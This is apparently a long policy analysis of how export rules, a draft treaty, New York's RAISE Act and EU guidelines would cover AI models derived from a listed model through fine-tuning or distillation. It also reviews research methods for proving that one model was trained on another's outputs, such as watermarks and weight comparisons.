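The United States briefly had something close to a weight-descent clause in its export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more to the list of controlled exports, as ECCN 4E091. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, with a presumption of refusal for most countries and an exception for companies based in the United States or eighteen allied countries.

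The entry defined "operations" as the calculations used in pretraining and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. Its worked example counts six operations per weight for each piece of training data, the same formula that gives Llama 3.1's training compute. Because the count carries over from one stage of training to the next, Birch would have started with Alder's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and added about 6 × 10²⁰ for fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, so it would have needed a licence just as Alder did. For models made outside the United States, a separate note effectively served as a weight-descent clause by including any version that someone had fine-tuned or quantized, meaning rounded to coarser numbers.

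The count left out "the collection and curation of the input training data". For Cedar, collecting the data takes more computation than training on it. At two operations per weight for each token, Alder needs about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP to write 11 billion tokens of answers. If Cedar has 70 billion weights, one training pass through those answers takes about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth as much.

The officials who wrote the rule partly anticipated distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the rule added the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, it added the teacher's training compute. A student trained only on Alder's answers would therefore have had Alder's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP added to its total and needed a licence.

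A realistic Cedar would not. Its developer would pretrain it on, say, 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Alder's answers would account for less than a thousandth of its training. To raise that share to a tenth, the developer would have to buy about 1.7 trillion tokens of Alder's output for about $17 million.

The rule treated descent from open-weight models as grounds for exemption, the opposite of the model clause. It didn't control published weights, and it exempted models that developers built on them unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations (2 × 10²⁵ in the rule's preamble) or a percentage limit, whichever was higher. Case C uses 10¹⁹ FLOP for each pass through the answers, less than a millionth of the operations limit. Case E would also be exempt if the graded model started from open weights. Even R1's entire training after pretraining,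 roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been far too small to end the exemption.

Case H would have needed a licence if its developer used 10²⁶ operations, because the rule didn't depend on any link with Alder. The rule exempted closed models that had used less compute than needed to match the best open-weight model on a combination of common benchmarks. The officials reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

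The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on API access, which it saw as a way to share the benefits of advanced models without releasing their weights. It argued that countries of concern could not train comparable weights of their own without thousands of advanced chips. That is a reasonable claim about frontier models, but it applies poorly to student models. Sixteen chips could have trained DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student of R1 in less than a week, starting from a base model that Alibaba had already released.

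Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091. Companies were due to start on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centres. The rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry therefore shows how officials drafted such a clause, but there is no record of how one works in practice.

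### A draft treaty that counts training runs

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

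The draft has no list of models and no descent clause. It regulates training runs, which it defines as any computation that optimises a model's weights, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets three thresholds:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over all the code and training data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
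- Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft bans further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans any training run.

The highest threshold is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3. The lowest is about what 16 H100 chips can do in a week, which the researchers consider too much for a hobbyist to reach by accident. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they used compute instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for its own threshold and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

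This section applies the draft to the eight cases, assuming that Alder existed before the treaty and that cases C and E start from older open-weight models. The models in cases B, D and G start from random weights and are Cedar's size. The small model in case F also starts from random weights, and because it has only 8 billion of them, its pretraining takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Case H uses as much compute as Alder did.

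| Case | Model clause | ECCN 4E091 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fine-tuned copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| B. Student from random weights | No | Only if over a tenth of its training used Alder's unpublished answers | Yes, bans it |
| C. Open-weight model fine-tuned on 10,000 answers | No | No | No |
| D. Model trained on web text with some of Alder's answers | No | No | Yes, bans it |
| E. Model that Alder only graded | No | No | Depends on the size of the run |
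| F. Developer's own smaller student | No | As for B | Yes, requires approval |
| G. Student of a student | No | Only if both students pass the one-tenth test | Yes, bans it |
| H. Independent model of equal ability | No | Yes | Yes, bans it |

The MIRI draft covers nearly the opposite cases from the model clause. It reaches models that start from random weights, because pretraining takes most of the compute, and it would ban cases B, D and G whether or not Alder was involved. But it doesn't reach Birch's fine-tuning, which falls well under the lowest threshold, so Birch need not tell the coalition about it. Neither the definitions nor the article on training adds Alder's compute to Birch's, or a teacher model's to its student's.

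In case F, the approval process could matter more than the amount of compute. Inspectors would see Alder's answers in the training data. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could keep distillation off that list. Below 10²² FLOP, there is no such check.

Case E depends on the size of the run. A reinforcement-learning run as large as R1's would exceed the limit of 10²³ for older models, at least if the computation spent generating attempts counts as training, which the definition leaves unclear. A run a tenth that size would need approval, and one a hundredth that size would face no requirements.

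The thresholds are also high compared with the compute distillation takes. Even the largest of DeepSeek's six students of R1, with 70 billion weights, needed an estimated 3.6 to 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone could repeat all six without notifying the coalition. The compute Alder used to write the answers wouldn't count either, even if it exceeded 10²² FLOP, because answering questions doesn't change a model's weights.

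Scher and colleagues can reply that this hardly matters for their purpose. They want to prevent an AI far more capable than any that exists, and a student model less capable than its teacher brings nobody closer to one. Their plan also depends on stopping before anyone trains a model that is catastrophic in ordinary use. They write that once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more intrusive.

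Their draft would, however, leave existing models in use, including Alder and the rest of the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Without approval, Alder's owner could lawfully change its weights only by training them with less than 10²² FLOP, but customers could go on collecting its answers. A developer could then use those answers to make the model in case C with a thousandth of the compute that requires a report. Combining the model clause with the draft's thresholds would cover Birch and every model trained from scratch at scale, but it would still miss case C unless the parties also listed the open-weight base.

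## Extending coverage to models trained on outputs

The most direct way to reach Cedar, and the $500 student in case C, is to make training on a covered model's outputs a ground for coverage. Drafters could add a fifth paragraph to the weight-descent clause:

> 5. This agreement also covers any model that anyone trained on text, probabilities or scores from a covered model.

This is the broadest form of output-derivation clause. Paragraph 4 can stay because it determines only what counts as descent. Cases B to G change from uncovered to covered. The other two verdicts stay the same, since Birch was already covered and the developer in case H never used Alder.

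Paragraph 5 is too sweeping because it would cover case D, whose developer picked up some of Alder's answers from web pages, and a shop that used 5,000 labels from Alder to train a small program to sort customer emails. New York and the European Commission have tried narrower approaches. New York included distilled models in its definition of a frontier model, and the Commission decided how much of a teacher model's computation to add to its student's total.

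### New York's distillation prong

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. It required large developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

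These duties applied to "frontier models". The text that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined two kinds. The first was a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The second, covered by the distillation prong, was a model that its developer made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

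The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger AI model, or "the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Almost every phrase in that definition excludes some models trained on other models' outputs.

Supervised learning means training towards a given target, such as a teacher's answer. The student in case E learns only from scores, by reinforcement, so the act would not have covered it on the usual meaning of the words.

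The act did not define "larger" and "smaller". If they refer to the number of weights, Cedar, with 70 billion, is smaller than Alder, with a trillion. But companies that sell access through an API seldom publish the size of their models, so New York would have needed help from the teacher's owner to show that a Chinese model with 671 billion weights was smaller than its teacher. The definition did not cover a student as big as its teacher.

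The phrase about similar capabilities added a capability test to a rule about descent. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came much closer to R1 in contest mathematics than in science, and the act has no standard for deciding whether that is similar enough. Cedar matches Alder in chemistry but probably in little else.

The prong also covered only one generation. The teacher had to qualify through its own operations and cost, so a model distilled from a distilled model, as in case G, did not qualify.

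The $5 million floor did the most to narrow the prong. The act counted only the compute in a model's "final training run" and valued it at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, Cedar's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $12 million, well over the floor. The training run in case C costs about $20. So the floor excluded students built on a downloaded base but not those pretrained from scratch, a distinction that has little to do with how dangerous they are.

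The term "final training run" is also unclear for a model built in stages. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3, then spent $294,000 turning V3's base model into R1. R1 is far below the floor if only the $294,000 counts, and just above it if both amounts count.

An earlier print from the New York State Senate set no minimum cost in its definition of a frontier model. It put the $5 million threshold in the definition of a "large developer", the only kind of company with obligations under the act. Moving the threshold to the definition of a frontier model also exempted cheap student models made by the biggest companies. If Alder's owner makes the eight-billion-weight model in case F, pretraining costs about $1.3 million, so the owner would have had no obligations for that model despite having full obligations for Alder.

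### Who the prong would have caught

Lobbyists attacked the prong as a threat to small companies. American Innovators Network's campaign page *Protect New York's Tech Economy* called for a veto and warned that the act applied to distilled models costing "just $5 million". The definition of a frontier model did cover such models, but the act placed duties only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. If Cedar was the only frontier model its developer had trained, the developer had spent about $12 million and had no duties under the act. The page also warned that the $100 million would include all of a company's research, but the signed text counted only final training runs.

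The prong's supporters wanted it to keep companies like DeepSeek subject to New York's rules, according to Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. It probably would not have covered DeepSeek, because the teacher model had to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In June 2025 the AI commentator Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, judged from Epoch AI's estimates that Grok 3 was likely the only model that large. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after R1 came out. If the estimates are right, R1 could not have been a student of any frontier model, however much it had learned from ChatGPT. At $5.6 million a run, DeepSeek would have needed 18 runs the size of V3's, all producing frontier models, to become a large developer.

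Later models might have qualified as more teachers passed 10²⁶. Zvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro, which estimated that probably no existing model met the prong and that by 2029 it would cover about six companies in addition to those training the largest models. This estimate is a chatbot's guess, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

### Why New York dropped it

In early December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with California's Senate Bill 53, with minimal changes, two people who had read her draft told Lapowsky. California's law has no distillation provision, so the proposal would have removed New York's. "They just let China off the hook," one of the two people said.

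The negotiations that followed led New York to enact a rule it had already agreed to repeal. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a second one with agreed changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless she got California's text, and that the sponsor, Alex Bores, saved several other provisions in the compromise. The prong had been law for 14 weeks when Hochul signed the second bill on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

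The recorded reasons for the repeal are general. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected to broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws. The amendment also dropped the $100 million cost threshold, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) likewise attributes to following California. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that a distillation rule cannot work, especially as nobody had tried to apply one.

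The closest thing to an argument about derived models came from the open-source side. In a June 2025 letter, the AI Alliance (2025) told legislators that duties on companies that "build AI derived from frontier models" would discourage open releases and deprive start-ups of free models they depend on. It also called an operation count a bad proxy for risk because small, efficient models already compete with the largest. That is true, and it is a good reason for something like the prong.

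The replacement text, from the New York State Senate (2026), defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations alone. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. It leaves out the operations a teacher used in its own training or in writing the student's data. To be a frontier developer, a company must also have used that much computing power itself. Birch therefore seems to be a frontier model under the new act, because Alder's operations count toward its total, but the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer and has no duties.

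### How the European Union counts a teacher's computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the act's preamble, the training total includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and "synthetic data generation", meaning the use of models to write training text.

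The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated July 18, 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority, but the guidelines set out the reading that the Commission enforces. Developers should count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex then settles the particular cases:

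- A developer who merges existing weights, or starts training from them, adds the compute that trained those weights.
- A developer who trains on synthetic data that is not public adds the compute that generated it, including discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count.
- Compute that generated publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because such text may be indistinguishable from other public text.
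- Compute that trained the parent model in a distillation does not count, and neither does compute that trained a reward model.
- Evaluations do not count, and neither do failed experiments in generating data if the developer throws the results away.

Compute used to generate training data counts only towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For the 10²³ FLOP threshold, which the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only the compute that directly updates the weights.

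The exemption for public data makes sense for case D, but it applies whether or not the developer knows which model produced the data. The researchers who imitated ChatGPT in 2023 trained on conversations that users had posted online, and they knew which model had written them. A developer could also publish its own synthetic data and so exclude the compute used to generate it from its total, but its competitors could then use the data.

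Developers can fairly object that they can't trace synthetic data to a final training set. A laboratory may generate text for many projects at once, filter it, have a second model rewrite what is left, and mix it with human writing. The annex removes part of the difficulty by counting discarded samples, so a developer needs to know only which generation jobs served a model. But it has no rule for dividing one dataset among five models, and the developer must still distinguish rejected samples, which count, from failed experiments, which don't. A customer who buys the text from another company can only guess how many operations each token took, because the seller's model is secret.

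### Three ways to add it up

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the teacher has a trillion weights and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 1.5 times as much as Alder. Training the student took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what it takes to train a model with 22 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generated 10¹⁰ tokens for the student's training. At two operations per weight, this took 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 2 × 10²² FLOP in total.

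| What the total includes | Total FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ | Where the method appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 2 × 10²⁴ | One fifth | New York's amended act, with a threshold of 10²⁶ |
| The student's training and the writing of its data | 2.02 × 10²⁴ | One fifth | The EU guidelines, for data that is not public |
| Both, and the teacher's training | 3.02 × 10²⁶ | 30 times | The 2025 U.S. export rule, in limited circumstances |

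Counting the compute used to generate the data raises the total by 1%. If the developer had thrown away nine tokens for every one it kept, generating the data would have taken ten times as much compute and the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁴, still far below the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, which for this student is thirty times the compute used to generate its data. So the difficulty of tracing synthetic data will seldom change whether a model is found to cross the threshold. To reach 10²⁵ this way, the developer would have to train on about four trillion generated tokens, which would cost $40 million at $10 per million tokens.

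Adding the teacher's training compute puts the student over the threshold, but the student's own training is less than 1% of the total. The shop's email sorter, trained on 5,000 labels, would also come out at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Because the total mostly reflects the teacher's training, the threshold becomes an output-derivation clause that covers every student of a sufficiently large teacher. This may be why the Commission left the parent out, although the annex gives no reason. The export rule's one-tenth test would also leave the teacher out here, because the generated text accounts for less than a thousandth of the student's training.

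Both laws also apply to models made without distillation, because both have ordinary compute thresholds. The table lists only the verdicts that differ from the weight-descent clause's. It assumes, as before, that Alder took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the models in cases B, D and G are Cedar's size.

| Case | Paragraph 5 | RAISE Act as signed | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fine-tuned copy | | Doubtful | |
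| B. Student from random weights | Covered | Covered, if matching Alder in chemistry is enough | |
| C. Open-weight model fine-tuned on 10,000 answers | Covered | | |
| D. Model trained on web text with some of Alder's answers | Covered | | |
| E. Model that Alder only graded | Covered | | |
| F. Developer's own smaller student | Covered | | Arguably covered |
| G. Student of a student | Covered | | |
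| H. Independent model of equal ability | | Covered | Covered |

Case A is doubtful under New York's first text because Birch's final training run was a fine-tuning job that cost about $1,100, far short of $100 million. In case F, the guidelines treat whatever a company develops from one of its own large pretraining runs as the same model, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw. Alder's duties might then apply to the small model too. But the small model also had its own pretraining run, so its developer could argue that it is a new, small model.

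Cedar comes out at 6.32 × 10²⁴ under the European count, which leaves it uncovered. Neither law changes the verdict on case C.

### How much text, and by accident or design

Treaty drafters could improve on both laws, but they would have to decide how much of Alder's text a student model may train on before the clause applies.

A share of total training is the wrong measure, because Alder's answers make up less than a thousandth of Cedar's training yet supply the ability that the treaty is about. Drafters could instead measure the share within the last stage of training, where Alder's answers might make up nearly all the data, but a developer can dilute that share by adding harmless text. A developer can't dilute an absolute number of answers this way, but the threshold would have to be about a thousand to cover a student model like the one Muennighoff and colleagues trained, and that would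 also cover the email sorter. A number works better when combined with a subject, for instance 1,000 answers on the chemistry of toxic agents.

Accidental training on another model's outputs is easier to deal with, at least on paper. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill on distillation now before Congress, requires that a person committing a "model extraction attack" query a closed model without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. In the version that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April, officials may infer this purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and their timing relative to another model's development. A developer who scraped Alder's answers along with the rest of the web would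 have no such purpose.

A treaty that exempts accidental training on a covered model's outputs should also deny the exemption to a developer who knew, or had good reason to know, that a dataset came mostly from a covered model. Otherwise Cedar's developer could have a friend post Alder's two million chemistry answers on a public site and then download them. Public datasets often name the model that wrote them, so knowledge would be fairly easy to show in many cases. The condition would do little when a broker hides the source.

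### Generations and mixed teachers

Paragraph 5 extends to later generations because it uses the word "covered". Once the paragraph covers Cedar, Cedar is itself a covered model, so the paragraph also covers its students, and then their students. If the drafters wrote "listed" instead, coverage would stop at Cedar.

New York's limit of one generation is simple and leaves little to prove. But a developer can get around it by training an intermediate model on Alder's answers, then training the final model on the intermediate model's answers. The intermediate model could be the one in case C, which costs about $520 to make.

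Students that lose some ability in each generation offer some protection, but it may take several generations to reach a harmless model. In the earlier example, where Alder scores 90, the danger line is 60 and each student keeps nine tenths of its teacher's score, successive students score 81, 73, 66 and 59, so the first harmless model is in the fourth generation. Real students vary much more, and some outdo their teachers. A rule with no limit on generations is safer if it exempts accidental training on outputs, because it then covers a model only if developers acted knowingly at every step. Without that exemption, coverage would spread from one generation of models to the next through web pages that contain model outputs.

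Models are often trained on the outputs of several other models. The export rule's test applied to each of these source models separately, so a developer who drew equally on eleven models would have stayed below the threshold, with about 9% from each. Adding up the outputs of all covered models would fix this.

Mixed teachers also make it harder to say where an ability came from. If Alder and an unlisted open-weight model both answered the same chemistry questions correctly, the student might have reached the same score without Alder. The developer would then have a fair case for an exemption, which it could support by training a second student without Alder's text. That would cost almost nothing for a model like the one in case C. Pretraining a second Cedar would cost another $12 million, but the developer could save most of that by restarting from a copy of the weights saved before the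 chemistry training.

### Binding a customer who broke no rule

Most of the law and politics of distillation concerns whether the model's owner permits it. The House bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's express consent. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation is "not inherently nefarious" and pointed out that Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

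Private terms of service are a weak basis even for a law against theft. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that they differ between companies, change often and forbid much that is harmless. Maldonado wants Congress to penalise account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development, academic research and security testing in the statute.

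A safety treaty has a different purpose, and permission is the wrong test for it. Maldonado notes that a distilled model may keep a frontier model's capabilities while losing its safeguards, and this can happen whether or not the teacher's owner agreed. If consent exempted a student from the treaty, Alder's owner could decide which models the treaty covers by selling licences to distil. Case F would be exempt from the start. New York's definition rightly made no mention of permission.

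The rule would then apply to customers who had paid for their answers and kept to the contract. This is legally possible because a treaty binds states, and each state can pass a statute that binds the companies on its territory, whatever their contracts allow. Applying the rule fairly is harder. A customer who trained a model on Alder's answers before the treaty existed had no warning, and a developer who buys a dataset from a broker may not know that Alder generated it. Drafters could apply the clause only to training that begins after a fixed date. They could also require sellers of API access to tell customers that a model is covered, and require developers to declare the teacher models they used.

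Duties could be light for most of these customers. The email sorter's owner might only have to keep a record, while the maker of Cedar would have to submit it for testing. Someone would have to distinguish the two models, and the $5 million floor is no help because the model in case C costs far less than that to train.

Customers in countries outside the treaty would have no obligations under it. Alder's government could forbid Alder's owner to sell to them unless they promised to follow the same rules, but that promise would be another term of service, with the same weakness when the customer is abroad.

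## Proving that a model was trained on another's outputs

To apply paragraph 5 to Cedar, an inspector would have to show that Cedar's developer trained it on Alder's answers. Evidence that the developer obtained those answers helps but doesn't prove that it used them for training. If the treaty exempts models that would have been just as capable without a covered teacher, the inspector also has to show that training on the answers made Cedar more capable. Most published tests are designed only to detect signs that a model was trained on another's outputs.

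Alder's owner can often prove from its request logs that somebody obtained the answers, and can sometimes identify who, as Anthropic says it did for several Chinese companies. But the logs don't prove that the answers were used for training, since a customer with two million chemistry answers may have used them to check a database of reactions. If the teacher is an open-weight model running on the developer's own chips, nobody else has any logs. Where logs exist, testers can also use them to find out which text to look for in the suspect model, which makes some of the tests below much stronger.

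### Style and memory

There were two good explanations for DeepSeek's V3 calling itself ChatGPT. More careful comparisons of style are also unreliable. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small base models, each time on about 1,000 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the 19 students that improved. They then tried to pick out each student's teacher from four candidates, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Counting shared word sequences and comparing the meaning of the answers both identified the teacher for all seven students of Llama, so either method would have looked perfect if tested only on Llama. Counting word sequences identified the teacher for only two of the six students of Qwen3, and comparing meaning for only one. Neither method identified the teacher for any of the six students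 of GPT-OSS.

Testers can also check whether the suspect model has memorized particular text, usually by looking for abnormally low loss on it. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tried this on the 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used to train s1. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, five older memorization tests scored between 0.43 and 0.48, and a new one designed for distilled models scored 0.855.

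Failing to find memorized text in a model is weak evidence that the model never saw that text. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark word for word after seeing the first 60% of each. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found almost no such recall, between 0.2% and 3.4%, in two student models that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-Math models. Those students may still benefit from having seen the questions.

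### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a low loss on Alder's answers may just mean that Alder writes predictably. Rawat and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much better the suspect predicts a candidate teacher's text than an earlier version of the suspect does:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect

Suppose the average loss per token on Alder's answers is 0.90 for the earlier version and 0.60 for the suspect. Alder's score is the difference, 0.30. If another candidate's answers give losses of 0.85 and 0.70, that candidate scores 0.15, and Alder leads by 0.15. With this correction, the researchers identified the right teacher for all 19 students. They also picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models, the six that DeepSeek distilled from it and a later version of s1.

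Those tests assumed that the true teacher was among the candidates. An inspector can't assume that, so the researchers also set a minimum lead below which they would accuse nobody. With that rule, they detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 whose teachers wrote reasoning traces but only one of Llama's seven. To measure false alarms, they removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often they accused one of the others. They never did when they had set the minimum lead using other students of the same teacher, but they accused the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases when the teacher was new to the test.

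The test also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the test never identified R1 as the teacher. If a company hides its model's traces, a rival or an inspector without the company's help may have only final answers to test with.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on R1 itself and found that o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. This supports OpenAI's suspicion only weakly. The earlier version they used was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which predates V3, so the score reflects everything DeepSeek changed in between, including V3's exposure to ChatGPT's answers on the web. A second check, for o1's tendency to use unusual characters, gave R1 a score about thirteen times as high as that of any student the researchers had trained on o1's outputs, which suggests that something besides distillation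 inflated it. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, built a test that gives a *p*-value, the probability that a model not trained on a teacher model's outputs would show at least as much evidence of such training as the suspect does. They trained 50 comparison models on the reasoning of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and 50 on reference answers from elsewhere, then measured which group the suspect resembled. Single examples barely separated the two groups, but combining the evidence from 500 questions separated them completely. With 50 comparison models not trained on the teacher's reasoning, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/51, or about 2%. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 such models, which is affordable for a model with three billion weights but not for a frontier model.

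The test also assumes that the testers can use logs to identify questions the suspect trained on and that they know how its developer trained it. None of the comparison models learned from a different teacher, so the result doesn't show that the test can tell Alder's students from those of a similar model.

### Watermarks that reach the student

A company can prepare for this question by watermarking its model's text. One watermark tested in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list", then makes those tokens more likely. About 25% of the tokens in ordinary text are green. Marked text contains many more, and anyone with the key can count them. About 100 tokens of marked text are enough to detect the watermark with a *p*-value of one in a million.

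A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the green tokens that the watermark favors, an effect the researchers call radioactivity. Detecting it takes many tokens. Suppose testers score 225,000 of the suspect model's predictions, as the researchers did in some experiments. If the suspect had not been trained on watermarked text, about 56,250 would be green, with a standard deviation of about 205. A count of 57,250 is only 25.4% of the total, but it is almost five standard deviations above the expected number and would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

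In the main experiment, the researchers had Llama-2-chat, with seven billion weights, write 100,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The smallest amount of marked text they could detect depended on what the tester had access to.

| What the tester has | Share of training text with the watermark | *p*-value below |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's weights and the logged answers | 1% | 10⁻³⁰ |
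| API access and the logged answers | 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The suspect's weights only | 5% | 10⁻⁵ |
| API access only | About 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

The watermark test can give strong false evidence that a model was trained on another's outputs if it counts phrases the model repeats from the testers' prompts, which contain watermarked text. Before Sander and colleagues excluded such repeats, models that had not been trained on watermarked text had an average *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰ when tested through an API. Afterwards the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

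*TextSeal* (2026) extended this to reasoning traces. A Meta team marked the traces of a teacher with 14 billion weights in three ways and trained a student with three billion weights on them. All three marks were detectable in the student, with a *p*-value as low as 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. That test needed both the student's weights and the exact traces used to train it. The team also ran its detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found no more false alarms than expected, but this check did not cover models trained without the marked traces.

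An outsider usually has only API access. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), another Meta paper, presents a stronger test for that situation. The testers collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions. They also collect the teacher's answers under its real key and under 999 decoy keys it had never used with customers. For each set of answers, they compute the direction in which training on it would move the weights of a small, unrelated model. After removing what all mathematics answers have in common, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If the suspect was not trained on the teacher's outputs, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

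The researchers trained 1,200 students, using 24 base models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one previous token and 45% when it depended on three. On the same answers, the 2024 test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students they missed had learned little mathematics from the teacher, so their test works best on the students that matter most for a treaty. It also works only in the subject the student learned from the teacher. The testers of Cedar would have to ask about chemistry, because a negative result on poetry would not show whether Cedar was trained on another model's outputs.

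The ranking is fair only if the teacher's owner chose the key before anyone tested the suspect. One of the 1,000 keys always comes first, so an owner who named its key afterwards could accuse anybody. A treaty could prevent this by requiring companies to deposit their keys with the inspectors beforehand. Watermarks can't help with text generated before the watermarking began. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released from August 2026, and the campaigns it has reported ended by June.

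### Why shared weights are easier to prove

If the inspectors have the weights of both Alder and Birch, they can compare them directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical lists of numbers and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. If Birch was made by fine-tuning Alder, and this changed the weights by a hundredth of their overall size, the similarity would be about 0.99995. For two unrelated lists of a billion random numbers centred on zero, it would almost always be within 0.0001 of zero, so testers would hardly need statistics to tell the two cases apart.

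*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested this on language models with about 30 million weights, using 21 pairs in which one model had inherited the other's weights and 24 in which it had not. The second group included three distilled students. Three methods of comparing weights separated the groups without error. The models were very small and there were few pairs, but the result fits the reasoning in the example.

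Weights can show how much each parent contributed to a merge. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recovered the proportions of one published merge to within 0.011 by comparing small samples of the weights. Such tests are useful because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, list no parent. Other tests, such as those in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) and *Who Built This Model?* (2026), compare statistical patterns in the weights of each layer.

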